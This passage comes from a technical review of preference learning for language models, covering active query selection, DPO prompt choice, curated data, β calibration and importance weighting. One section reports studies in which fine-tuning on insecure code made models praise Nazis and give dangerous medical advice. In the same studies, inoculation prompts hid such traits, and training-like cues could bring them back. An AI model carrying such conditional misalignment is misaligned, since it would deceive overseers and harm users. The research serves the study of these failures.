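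They prove that this can save many labels. In their example, each pair tests a different one of d features. The user's preference is strong (a gap of 1) on every feature except one, where the gap is only ε. A rule based on uncertainty alone spreads labels almost evenly across the features and needs on the order of d/ε² labels. Their rule stops testing a feature once the winner is clear, and needs about d + 1/ε². With 15 features and a weakest gap of 0.1, that is about 1,500 labels against 115, ignoring constants and logarithms.

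Ordinary uncertainty sampling also selects close calls, but it doesn't account for how much information the learner already has about them. In a simulation with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, it kept selecting the hard pairs. These all tested much the same thing, so the learner gained little information about the easy pairs, and the method did far worse than every other. On real preference data, it started slowly and then caught up. A method that selected pairs to cover the range of features, without using the answers, started well and then stalled. Zhao and Jun's rule did well both early and late.

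Choosing close pairs and choosing pairs with large gaps serve different purposes, so the two rules conflict less than they seem to. Zhao and Jun want a reward model that predicts the winner of every pair, including the close ones, which a learner can hardly do without asking about close pairs. They trained only the final layer of a reward model and did not fine-tune a language model. Close pairs are less useful for fine-tuning with DPO. If the true gap is 0.1 and β = 1, a person picks the better reply only about 52% of the time, so nearly half of the labels would train the model to prefer the worse reply.

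Melikidze and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In their main comparison, InfoMax, which selects pairs with uncertain results, did worse than random selection for fine-tuning but at least as well for reward models. A developer should therefore decide whether the labels will be used for fine-tuning or for a reward model before choosing a selection rule.

### Choosing prompts

A learner can also choose which prompts to use. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes several replies to each prompt and a separate reward model scores them. For every pair of replies, the scores give a probability that one is preferred to the other. The variance of these probabilities across all pairs is the prompt's preference variance, which ranges from 0 to 0.25.

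Suppose a prompt has four replies with rewards 0, 0, 3 and 3. Replies with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning, and a reply worth 3 beats one worth 0 about 95% of the time. The preference variance is 0.14. If the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 3, the variance falls to 0.10, although the gap between the best and worst replies is the same. If all four rewards are equal, the variance is 0. A question such as "Are you an AI assistant?" would have a low preference variance because the replies hardly differ.

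Guo and colleagues prove that the size of a DPO update from a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance. A prompt with low variance can therefore produce only a small update, but one with high variance may produce a small update too. The cube root also makes the limit loose, since cutting the variance to a hundredth lowers the limit only to about a fifth.

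The experiments compared models trained on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, a random half, and the half with the lowest variance. Across two models and two datasets, the high-variance half beat the random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points on a win rate adjusted for reply length. It also beat prompts chosen for the largest gap between any two replies. These gains are modest but consistent, and come from choosing prompts, which Melikidze and colleagues' system did not do.

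In Guo and colleagues' most striking result, a model trained on the top 10% of prompts by preference variance won 37.0% of its comparisons, while one trained on all the prompts won 36.4%. They did not report a model trained on a random 10%, so this doesn't show that preference variance was the reason. Using fewer prompts could itself have helped, since the Olmo 3 developers found that smaller sets sometimes work better with DPO. Guo and colleagues call the labels in this test human, but Melikidze and colleagues describe the dataset, UltraFeedback, as synthetic data judged by a model.

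### Sets that people curate

People can choose preference data by picking individual examples or by writing a rule for collecting them. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, specialists picked the examples. Melikidze and colleagues note that the Olmo 3 developers followed a fixed rule. The developers paired a large model's reply with a small model's and assumed that the large model's was better, so nobody had to label the pairs.

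Melikidze and colleagues tested a version of this rule in their trial, using two Qwen models of 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. It improved the fine-tuned language model by 13.7 points, slightly more than either of their active rules. But it improved the reward model by only 10.0 points, far less than random pairs did, and its advantage in fine-tuning shrank sharply when they replaced DPO with either of two similar methods. They attribute this to a lack of variety. Since every pair compares the same two models, a reward model might learn to recognise their styles instead of what makes a reply good.

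The trial also allows a rough comparison with datasets curated by other developers. Melikidze and colleagues took the prompts from these datasets, collected new replies from their 30 models, and compared the resulting pairs with the originals.

| Prompts and pairs | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, original pairs | 4.4 | 37.7 |
| Skywork, random new pairs | 3.3 | 22.3 |
| Skywork, DeltaUCB | 9.5 | 26.2 |
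| Tulu 3, original pairs | 4.3 | 29.7 |
| Tulu 3, random new pairs | 5.2 | 36.0 |

The Skywork developers had curated their 80,000 pairs for training reward models. The curated pairs produced much better reward models than the learner's choices did, but much worse fine-tuned language models. On the Tulu 3 prompts, even random new pairs produced a better reward model than the curated ones. The replies and labels changed along with the selection, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of expert choice.

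Curated sets can also consist of demonstrations. Oh and colleagues cite LIMA, a 2023 instruction set, to support the idea that a small, carefully curated collection can teach a model how to respond because the model has already gained its knowledge in pretraining. They use this idea to explain why random pairs did so well in their own trial. If the model needs only a little guidance on style, almost any varied sample may provide it.

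### A fair test of expert and learner

None of these trials has an expert and a learner choose from the same replies. A fair test could start with several thousand prompts and ten replies to each, some from the model being trained and some from stronger and weaker ones. For every prompt, an expert would pick the two replies that seem most useful for teaching the model, the learner would pick two with its own rule, and a script would pick two at random. Other people would label all the pairs without knowing how each was chosen.

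The researchers would train identical copies of the model on the three sets and repeat each training run. In Melikidze and colleagues' trial, the average benchmark score varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. With five runs per set and similar variation, the test could reliably detect a difference of a little over one point. That would be enough to confirm a gain as large as the one from large-gap pairs, but not a very small advantage for either side.

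The researchers also need to decide how to set the budget, because experts take time to choose pairs. If an expert spends two minutes reading ten replies and picking a pair, and a labeller spends one minute judging it, the learner could have three pairs labelled in the same paid time. The researchers should therefore compare the sets once with equal numbers of pairs and once with equal cost. They should also check whether the experts and the learner chose replies of different lengths, and test the models on kinds of request that the training prompts did not include.

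Experts might choose better examples if they could see the model's predictions, just as people searching for a classifier's errors did better once they had immediate feedback. To test this, the researchers could show the predictions to half of the experts. If only those experts chose better examples than the learner, expert knowledge would not be enough without information about what the model still gets wrong.

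## Whether language models take account of who chose their examples

People generalise more narrowly when they believe a teacher picked the examples. A language model can do the same only if something in its training or its prompt indicates who picked them.

### What the loss leaves out

Preference training usually minimises a loss for each labelled pair:

loss = −log P(preferred over rejected)

The choice formula calculates P from the rewards the model currently assigns. Suppose the user preferred a 140-word reply to a 160-word one, and the model gives the shorter reply a reward 2 points higher. With β = 1, the loss is 0.13. The loss is the same whether the user picked the pair because its replies fall on either side of a 150-word limit, the assistant picked it to resolve an uncertainty, or a script drew it at random. A reward function that always favours shorter replies can fit this pair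 as well as one with a 150-word limit.

A full account of the evidence would have two factors:

P(pair, label | R) = P(pair | R) × P(label | pair, R)

Here R is what the user wants. The standard loss keeps the second factor and drops the first, which amounts to assuming weak sampling, meaning that the choice of pair doesn't depend on R. This loses no information about R if the assistant or a script picked the pair, but if the user did, training ignores the evidence about R in that choice. The chooser still affects the result, but only by determining which pairs appear and how often.

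Fine-tuning on demonstrations has the opposite bias. Its loss is −log of the probability that the model gives to the reply itself. Suppose training uses three formal replies from the log of five formal and ten casual ones. A model that writes only the formal replies gives each one three times the probability that a model writing all 15 does, so training favours it by 27 to 1, the same ratio as under strong sampling. This happens even if the assistant wrote the three replies and the user merely approved them. Training a real model doesn't involve just two such simple options, but it pushes in this direction.

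### Narrow rules in a prompt

A prompt can state who picked the examples, and the model can reason about that information. The closest tests use the number game, in which people see a few numbers that a computer program produced and judge whether it would also produce others. If the program produced 16, 4 and 2, it might be listing even numbers or powers of 2. There are 50 even numbers and seven powers of 2 up to 100, so under strong sampling the three examples favour powers of 2 by about 364 to 1.

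In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) gave five models this game and a similar one about cities. For the number game, they compared the models' answers with those of 606 people. People moved towards the narrowest rule as examples accumulated, but the models mostly did not when given only the task description. Llama-3-8B answered "yes" for 85% of the numbers, compared with 24% for people.

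When the prompt also listed the mathematical properties of each number, GPT-4o's answers came close to people's. It had not used these properties unprompted, though it answered direct questions about them almost perfectly. A list showing that every example is a power of 2 also draws attention to that feature, and in Caplan's model of word learning, that attention is enough to produce narrow answers. Because the prompt always attributed the numbers to a computer program, the experiment can't show whether a different source would have changed the answers.

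The five models date from 2024 or earlier, but later ones still differ from people in this game. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, found that models relied more on mathematical rules, while people also judged by similarity and could generalise from a single example. *CogGym* (2026) includes an example with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. After seeing 15, 39 and 35, every model answered in all ten runs that 41 was likely, because all the numbers were odd. Only two of 11 people agreed.

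Strong sampling could justify the people's caution. "Numbers from 15 to 39" covers 25 numbers and "odd numbers" covers 50, so three examples favour the first by 8 to 1 if both seemed equally likely beforehand. But the researchers selected this case because models and people disagreed on it, so it is weak evidence of how often they disagree.

### Why someone passed on the information

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, varied the speaker's motive. Two players estimated how many more blue than yellow circles a picture contained, and the first player saw easier pictures with the same answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing second, made a guess and then saw either the first player's advice or the first player's own answer, which the model had "spied". Like people, both models moved their guesses further towards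 the spied answer than towards the advice. They also moved further when the players shared a reward than when the players competed.

The models were therefore sensitive to a stated difference in how the information reached them. Here they gave less weight to deliberate communication, since an adviser may want to mislead. They should give more weight to an example from a helpful teacher, but the experiment didn't test that because nobody in it selected examples.

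The sensitivity was also much weaker outside simple settings. In short scenarios where characters with stated incentives recommended something, GPT-4o's judgements correlated at 0.91 with a Bayesian model of how far to trust each speaker. For 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, the correlation did not exceed 0.19 for any combination of model and prompt. Reminding the models to consider the channel's motives raised the highest correlation to 0.31. An assistant that reads once, early in a long conversation, that the user picked the examples might likewise fail to use that information later.

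Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skepticism*, come closer to the question. They compare deliberate teaching with incidental exposure in translation lessons and report that models distinguish the two. But their results are not usable as evidence, because all 30 correlations they give for models judging language tutors (three for each of ten existing models) match, to three decimal places, the figures that Wu and colleagues had published for a different task.

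### Models as teachers

To learn from a teacher's choice of example, a model has to infer why the teacher chose it. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) instead tested models as teachers, a role in which the model has to work out what a student lacks.

The student moves through a network of points, collecting rewards, but knows only some of the connections. The model, as the teacher, sees the whole network and the student's route, and may reveal one connection. In one worked example in the instructions, the student visits points worth 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 4. The second point also connects to one worth 3, and a student who knew this would have gone there instead. The teacher should therefore reveal that connection, which raises the total to 6.

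Each run of a model covered 40 such problems without feedback. The researchers checked which of several strategies best predicted the model's choices. For most models, it was the strategy of an ideal teacher, who infers from the route which connections the student doesn't know. A simpler rule, revealing the connection between the most valuable points, explained the models' choices less often than it explained people's. Much the same networks were hard for seven of the models as for people, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.89.

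A second experiment made the inference explicit by requiring some models to first mark three connections that the student probably didn't know. The models marked sensible ones but didn't reliably teach better afterwards, and some taught worse. The same exercise had improved people's teaching, even after they stopped doing it.

Harootonian and colleagues caution that a model could have learned a shortcut that imitates the ideal teacher without representing what the student knows. The experiment also can't show that models make the reverse inference. In the rectangle game, people often interpreted a teacher's points correctly only if they had just played the teacher themselves. It would be easy to check whether the same practice helps models.

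### Sources that proved reliable

Fine-tuning can take account of a source without any change to the loss, provided that the source is marked in the training text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages:

1. They gave famous people made-up aliases and trained the model on questions and answers about them, along with statements of who each alias was. Every statement began with one of two random strings. Statements with the first string always agreed with the answers, and statements with the second never did.
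2. They trained the model on statements about new aliases, with no questions. These statements were all true, whichever string they carried.

Afterwards the model answered questions about the new aliases slightly better if the statements had carried the reliable string, and the difference was statistically significant. The model had fitted both kinds of statement equally well during training, so the string affected how far the model generalised from a statement. When the string in the first stage agreed with the answers only half the time, the model did not distinguish between the two kinds of statement.

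When the researchers asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better on statements with a string it had never seen before than on those with the reliable string. The reason is unclear, but the model may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to trust the reliable one.

This experiment varies the source's reliability, not who chose the examples. Who chose an example doesn't affect whether it is true, but it does affect what can be inferred about the cases left out. The mechanism could still carry over, since a line such as "the user picked this example" might change what a model learns if the model had already learned from other data what such a line predicts.

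### Stated purposes and instructions

The stated purpose of an example can also change what fine-tuning teaches. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) revisits a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that models fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user went on to behave badly on unrelated topics, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The original experiments did not find this wider misbehavior in models fine-tuned on a control dataset in which the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes.

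Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produce a similar effect on purpose. They add to the training examples an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove it at test time. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model twice on the same capitalised Spanish answers, with a different instruction in the training prompt each time. When the instruction was to respond in Spanish, 75% of the model's replies to a new prompt asking for concise answers were in capitalised English. When the instruction was to use capitals, 96% were in ordinary Spanish.

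Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. Suppose the model would start its answer with a Spanish word 1% of the time without the instruction and 90% of the time with it. The loss pushes the model towards that word in proportion to one minus the word's probability, and the instruction lowers that factor from 0.99 to 0.10. The meaning of the instruction also matters. For insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code prevented most of the spread, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors did not. Tan and colleagues think the educational requests work the same way.

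These interventions partly hide the trait instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational dataset behaved badly when test prompts resembled the training requests. After inoculation, even a system prompt with the opposite meaning could trigger the behaviour. Training on the model's own outputs weakened this effect but did not remove it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same weakness in a related method, where a cue from training raised misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51 on one set of test questions and from 0.17 to 0.37 on another. Whether a prompt brings a trait back may depend more on the model's internal state than on the prompt's wording. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), similarity between internal states was a better predictor of which prompts would do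 this than similarity between texts, although this evidence is correlational.

The educational requests vary the stated purpose and inoculation varies an instruction, but neither varies who chose the examples. Both still suggest a risk in labelling examples by who chose them. If every expert-chosen example in the training data includes a line saying that an expert chose it, the model may learn to follow the expert's preferences mainly when that line is present.

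### A test that changes only the account

No published study seems to have given language models identical examples and changed only what the models were told about who chose them. Shafto and colleagues did this with people, using widgets, and the design would be easy to adapt to language models.

Each prompt would describe the same log of 15 replies and show three formal ones that the user approved. Only the sentence about who picked them would vary. The model would then say whether the user would accept a casual reply. Starting from even odds between "formal only" and "any tone", the correct answers are:

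| Account in the prompt | Chance that the user accepts a casual reply |
|---|---|
| The user searched the log for three good replies | 4% |
| The assistant picked three replies, and the user approved them | 50% |
| A script picked three at random, and the user approved them | 50% |
| The user took the first three in the log without reading them, then approved them | 50% |

The last account is included because a model might give more weight to any example connected with the user's choice. A model that reasons about sampling should treat this account the same way as the one involving the script. The experiment would also need versions in which all three replies are casual or share some other feature, so that a general preference for formal or casual writing can't produce the result. With yes-or-no answers, about 400 invented users per account would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference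 of ten percentage points.

A fine-tuning version of the experiment would put the same sentences into the training prompts of identical copies of a model. Since the model may have no reason to use them, the researchers could borrow Krasheninnikov and colleagues' first stage and train it beforehand on many invented users. The examples these users searched for would reflect their tastes, while the assistant's picks they approved would include replies they merely tolerate. The researchers would then train the copies on new users with identical examples but different accounts of who chose them, and test each copy with and without the sentence giving that account. If the accounts made a difference only when the sentence was present, the model would have learned a response to the sentence. If the difference remained without the sentence, the account would have changed what the model learned about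 the user.

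## How to weight expert examples against the learner's own queries

An assistant that learns from a user's examples and from answers to its own questions will sometimes find that the two conflict. Bayes' theorem gives a way to combine them. The assistant starts with its prior belief in each possible reward function R and multiplies it by how probable each piece of evidence would be if R were correct:

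P(R | example, answer) ∝ P(R) × P(example | R, β of examples) × P(answer | R, β of answers)

The formula has no separate bonus for expertise. Each source gets its own β, and a higher β makes that source count for more.

### When an example and an answer conflict

Suppose the assistant is deciding between two reward functions, A and B, and the user could write three kinds of reply:

| | Short reply | Detailed reply | Bulleted list |
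|---|---|---|---|
| Reward under A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward under B | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The user writes a short reply as a demonstration. The assistant then asks whether a short or a detailed reply is better, and the user picks the detailed one. The demonstration is exp(β of demonstrations) times as probable under A as under B, and the answer is exp(β of answers) times as probable under B as under A. From even odds, the odds for A become

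exp(β of demonstrations − β of answers)

| β of demonstrations | β of answers | Odds for A | Confidence in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 1 | 3 | 1 to 7.4 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 to 2.2 | 31% |
| 0.02 | 1 | 1 to 2.7 | 27% |

The same two pieces of evidence can favour either reward function, depending only on the two coefficients. The last two rows use values from Bıyık and colleagues, who set β to 0.02 for most demonstrations and 0.2 for simulated ones without human error. The implied β for answers was 1. A demonstration can be informative even at such a low β because it is a choice among so many options.

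The denominators of the choice formula cancel in this example because A and B give the same three scores. In general they don't cancel, but Bıyık and colleagues still leave them out for demonstrations. Suppose a third reward function, C, scores every reply at 2. With β = 1, a user with reward A writes the short reply 67% of the time and a user with reward C writes it 33% of the time, so the demonstration should favour A over C by 2 to 1. Without the denominators, A and C tie. Omitting them avoids a sum over every possible behaviour, but it gives too much credit to reward functions that score everything highly.

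β shouldn't depend on who picked the example. A learner that asks about close calls will get less consistent answers, but the formula already predicts this from the small gap in reward. Lowering β as well would penalise those answers twice.

The same multiplication works for more than two sources. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) models six kinds of feedback, including ratings and corrections, as choices from different sets of options.

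### Estimating β

If a person picks the better of two options with probability p, and the options differ in reward by a known gap, the choice formula gives

β = ln(p / (1 − p)) / gap

Someone who is right 73% of the time about a gap of 1 has a β of about 1, and someone who is right 95% of the time has a β of about 3. If the gap is unknown, asking both people about the same pair still shows that the second β is three times the first. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) tested this method on two simulated teachers with β values of 0.01 and 1. After rescaling the estimates so that the larger was 1, they found a mean squared error of 0.061. They call this accurate, but the typical error is about 0.25, which is small enough to tell a reliable teacher from a nearly random one but too large to determine how many times more reliable the first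 one is.

Comparing demonstrations with answers is harder, because they aren't choices between the same two options. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) calibrate β by giving a person a known reward function to pursue, collecting feedback of each type, and picking the value that makes the feedback most probable. In simulated grid worlds, they calibrated on five pieces of feedback for each of four reward functions. The learner then inferred an unknown reward function about as well as if it had known the true β. When the simulated person was very unreliable, it did much better than with β = 1.

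They also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If a user picks the better of two replies only 62% of the time (β = 0.5 with a gap of 1) but the assistant assumes β = 3, a single mistaken choice cuts its confidence in the truth from 50% to 5%. If the user's true β is 3 but the assistant assumes 0.5, one correct choice raises its confidence only to 62%, but six raise it to 95%, so underestimating β mostly means asking more questions.

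Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring on the low side. With two sources, this is safe only if both estimates are low. Suppose the true values are 2 for demonstrations and 1 for answers, so the evidence in the conflict above should favour A with 73% confidence. Underestimating only the first value, at 0.5, lowers that to 38%, because it gives the answers to the learner's queries too much weight relative to the expert's demonstrations.

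A single coefficient also can't correct a systematic mistake. In the simulations, fitting β helped when people were short-sighted or paid too much attention to extreme moments, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen. An owner who always drives more boldly than they want their car to would pose a similar problem. A low β would give their driving less weight, but the driving would still be evidence for a bolder style than they want.

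The evidence from real people is limited. Seven participants each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions, using deliberately slippery controls for the demonstrations. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the learner could choose which type of feedback to ask for.

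### Which to collect first

To prove that demonstrations should come before questions, Bıyık and colleagues compare two totals:

1. With the demonstration first, the total is the information in the demonstration plus what the best remaining question adds to it.
2. With the question first, the total can be split the same way, into the information in the demonstration plus whatever the question adds to it. But the learner chose this question before seeing the demonstration, so it adds no more than the best one would.

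In the length example, the assistant learns more if it asks its question after seeing the user's pair of examples. The word limit is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the pair narrows it to a band of 100 words, such as 101 to 200, which provides 3.3 bits. An assistant that has seen the pair can then ask about the middle of the band and gain another bit. If it instead asks whether 501 words is acceptable before seeing the pair, the answer adds nothing that the pair doesn't also reveal, so its total is still 3.3 bits.

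The theorem assumes that the person would give the same demonstration before or after the learner's queries. This assumption suits someone who shows a task without knowing what the learner has asked, but not an expert who chooses examples after seeing the learner's mistakes. Such an expert might do better by waiting. The theorem also assumes that the learner has a correct model of the person, and its proof is secure only for a single question.

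In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, having a demonstration mattered much more than whether it came before the questions. They tested four tasks with 100 random reward functions each, using one demonstration and 15 questions. Starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better, and they used a single demonstration because more would have made that difference very small. Leaving the demonstration out made results much worse, especially in the first few questions. In a separate experiment, a learner with one demonstration and ten questions did as well as a learner with no demonstration and 30 questions in a driving task, 35 in a moon-landing task and 20 in a robot-arm task.

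Ghosal and colleagues object to the common routine of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons. They found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people are unreliable, even if β is the same for both. Someone acting almost at random will usually demonstrate something uninformative, but the learner can still choose two options worth comparing. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about when to use a demonstration the learner will get anyway. Whether to ask for one depends on β.

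### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues' rule is to stop asking questions once none is worth its cost. The proof behind the rule relies on the overlap in information between answers, which means that a list of questions can't provide more information than the sum of what each would provide if asked now. If every question costs more than it gains, then every list does too.

The proof covers only lists of questions fixed in advance. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the user wants replies in French, and if so, they are equally likely to want the formal or the informal "you". Asking about the language gains 0.47 bits. Asking about the form of address gains only 0.1 bits, because a user who wants English would answer at random. If each question carries a penalty of 0.5 bits, the rule stops immediately. But an assistant that asks about the language, and then asks about the form of address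 only if the answer is French, gains 0.57 bits on average, which is more than the average penalty of 0.55 bits. The rule can therefore stop slightly too early when one answer would make another question worthwhile.

The researchers tuned the stopping rule's penalty for asking questions on 100 simulated users, then tested the rule on 100 others. It stopped close to the best point in all four tasks. Asking questions can be slow in practice, however. In the study where 15 people trained a robot arm, the system took about 45 seconds to produce each question, and participants did not find its method easier than giving five demonstrations.

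### Correcting for the learner's choice of cases

β accounts for how reliable an answer is, but not for how common that kind of case is in everyday use. A learner that picks its own examples usually picks too many hard ones, which distorts its estimate of how often it makes mistakes.

Suppose the assistant misjudges 2% of the 900 easy replies in a log and 40% of the 100 hard ones. Its overall error rate is 5.8%, or 58 mistakes in 1,000 replies. It asks the user about 50 easy replies and 50 hard ones, and finds one mistake among the easy ones and 20 among the hard ones. From this sample, its error rate appears to be 21%.

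Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, correct this by weighting each labelled example by 1/p, where p is the probability that the learner would ask about it. Each easy reply had a 1 in 18 chance of selection, so the one mistake among them counts as 18. Each hard reply had a 1 in 2 chance, so the 20 mistakes among them count as 40. The total is 58 again. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) notes that this estimate is right on average for any selection rule, as long as every item has some chance of selection.

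The distortion can also affect what the learner concludes. In the earlier example of an assistant that can learn only one length limit, 150 words was better than 400 because only 20% of requests are about coding. If 80% of the assistant's queries are about coding, 400 looks better, and the assistant makes four times as many errors as necessary. Weighting by 1/p restores the true mix. An assistant that could learn both limits wouldn't need the correction, because the extra coding queries would only teach it the coding limit more precisely. The Bayesian formula assumes that the true rule is among the candidates, so it doesn't need these weights either.

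Large weights make the results unstable, since a single unlikely pick can dominate the total. Even if every item has at least a 10% chance of selection, the general guarantee from Beygelzimer and colleagues allows for up to 200 times as many labels as ordinary training needs. Their algorithm limits this problem by basing each item's chance of selection on how much the plausible rules disagree about it, so it mostly skips items whose labels would barely affect which rule it chooses.

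Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, adapt the correction to a learner that picks from a fixed pool and never picks the same item twice. For a pool of N items and M labels, the weight of the m-th pick is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

where q is the probability of picking that item next. With 1,000 items and 100 labels, a first pick that was ten times as likely as under random selection gets a weight of 0.19, and one that was a tenth as likely gets 9.1. If the learner picks at random, every weight is 1.

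These weights improved linear regression but slightly harmed most of the neural networks that Farquhar and colleagues tested. On a set of handwritten digits with unbalanced classes and some wrong labels, a network trained with the weights was less accurate than one trained without them. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to a second bias in the opposite direction. Flexible models fit their training data too closely, which makes their training error look too low, while picking hard examples makes it look too high. The two biases partly cancel, so correcting only one can make the model worse. Linear regression benefits from the correction because it can't overfit much.

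These networks had about 80,000 parameters, so the result may not hold for large language models, but it gives no reason to expect importance weights to help there. Testing is different because a model can't overfit to test items it never trained on. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same correction to estimate a language model's error from a small, deliberately chosen set of labelled test items. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) also aims for estimates that are right on average.

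### Why the correction doesn't suit expert picks

*On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that the exact correction is possible because a learner can record the probability of each of its picks. Nobody knows these probabilities for an expert, who couldn't say how likely they were to choose a particular 140-word reply.

*Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) addresses a similar problem in consumer data, where people can compare only the products they have come across. It estimates the probability that each comparison was observable and weights the comparison by the inverse of that probability. A developer could likewise model which replies experts tend to pick from a log and weight each picked reply by the inverse of its probability of being picked. But this can't correct for kinds of reply that an expert would never pick. In the example with 58 mistakes,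 an expert who overlooks all the hard replies would miss 40 of the mistakes, so even with perfect weights for the easy replies, the estimate would be 1.8% instead of 5.8%. The method also doesn't apply to examples that an expert writes from scratch, because they aren't picked from a log.

Undoing an expert's selection can also discard information. Weights that made the user's 150-word and 151-word replies resemble an average sample of the log would remove the most useful information in the pair. The Bayesian approach is to include the probability of the user's choice in the likelihood, as the size principle does. However, a learner that overinterprets the choice can become confidently wrong. For measuring error, a small random sample is simpler and safer than reweighting the expert's examples.

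### Loss weights and mixing ratios

Developers of large models usually set each source's share of the training data, or multiply each example's loss by a weight, rather than calculate a full Bayesian posterior. With 1,000 expert-chosen pairs and 9,000 learner-chosen ones, equal weights give the expert's pairs 10% of the total. Giving each expert-chosen pair a weight of 9 raises this to half, but the result then depends heavily on relatively few examples. By a standard formula for effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), the 10,000 pairs then give a result about as stable as 3,600 equally weighted ones would.

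Raising a pair's loss weight from 1 to 3 has a different effect from raising its β from 1 to 3. When the model rates both replies equally, either change triples the pressure to separate them. Once the model rates the preferred reply 2 points higher, the pressure is almost 50 times as strong with the higher weight as with the higher β. A high β treats the label as reliable, so a small gap between the replies is enough to explain it. A high weight acts like extra copies of the pair, which keep pushing the replies apart.

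Recent methods calculate each example's weight from the data instead of from who chose the example. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies data weighting to reward models because preference data come from many sources and often rely on language models as judges. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) calculates a weight for each training pair to try to stop a reward model from relying on superficial cues. It estimates how giving each pair more weight would change the model's loss on different parts of a benchmark, works backwards to the weights that should produce the desired change, and retrains the model with them. A developer could use either approach on a mixture of expert-chosen and learner-chosen pairs. The weights would favour pairs that improve results on the target benchmark, so an expert's example of a rare problem could get a low weight just because the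 benchmark doesn't include that problem.

There is little evidence on mixing ratios beyond individual projects, such as the box-folding robots and Olmo 3, and neither gives a ratio that others could copy.

### A few good labels or many weak ones

Xu and colleagues prove a rule for combining labels of different quality. If weak labels are wrong at random with probability ε, then N of them are worth

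N(1 − 2ε)²

correct labels.

| Share of weak labels that are wrong | Correct labels that 1,000 weak ones are worth |
|---|---|
| 5% | 810 |
| 10% | 640 |
| 25% | 250 |
| 40% | 40 |
| 50% | 0 |

If there are 300 correct labels, adding 1,200 that are wrong a quarter of the time is like adding another 300 correct ones. This lowers the guaranteed limit on how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one by a factor of √2, or about 1.4.

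The rule assumes that errors are random, but a model labelling its own answers tends to repeat the same mistakes. Xu and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model's own labels help only when it is already fairly good at the task. The table shows the percentage of test problems that Llama3-8B solved when the researchers supplemented the judge's pairs with self-labelled pairs, new problems that the model wrote and labelled itself, or both.

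| Training data | School maths | Competition maths | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's pairs only | 36.4 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| Plus self-labelled pairs | 41.2 | 12.1 | 15.2 |
| Plus new problems | 39.9 | 13.3 | 13.9 |
| Plus both | 43.6 | 14.5 | 16.0 |

Self-labelled pairs from the original problems added almost nothing in competition maths, where the model initially solved under 5% of problems. The complete method reached only 8.5% in the first round, compared with 11.4% for random pairs labelled by the judge. It overtook the random pairs in the third round, after the model had improved.

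Xu and colleagues gave every pair the same weight and controlled quality by discarding pairs on which the model's answers disagreed too much. Results were best when they required four or five of the eight answers to agree, because a lower threshold kept too many wrong labels and a higher one left too few pairs. A developer who knew the error rate could instead include it in the likelihood, as Christiano and colleagues did when they assumed people answer at random 10% of the time.

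### Choosing whom to ask

A learner with several possible labellers can also decide whom to ask. Suppose a specialist has a β of 3 and a crowdworker a β of 1, and the assistant starts at even odds about which of two replies is better. The information in one answer depends on the gap between the replies:

| Gap in reward | Specialist | Crowdworker | Price ratio at which they are equally good value |
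|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.016 bits | 0.0018 bits | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.72 bits | 0.16 bits | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1.00 bits | 0.87 bits | 1.1 |

If a specialist charges three times as much as a crowdworker, the assistant should send close comparisons to the specialist and obvious ones to the crowdworker. This assumes that both have the same preferences. A specialist in tax law may judge accuracy reliably but not know how long a reply the user will tolerate.

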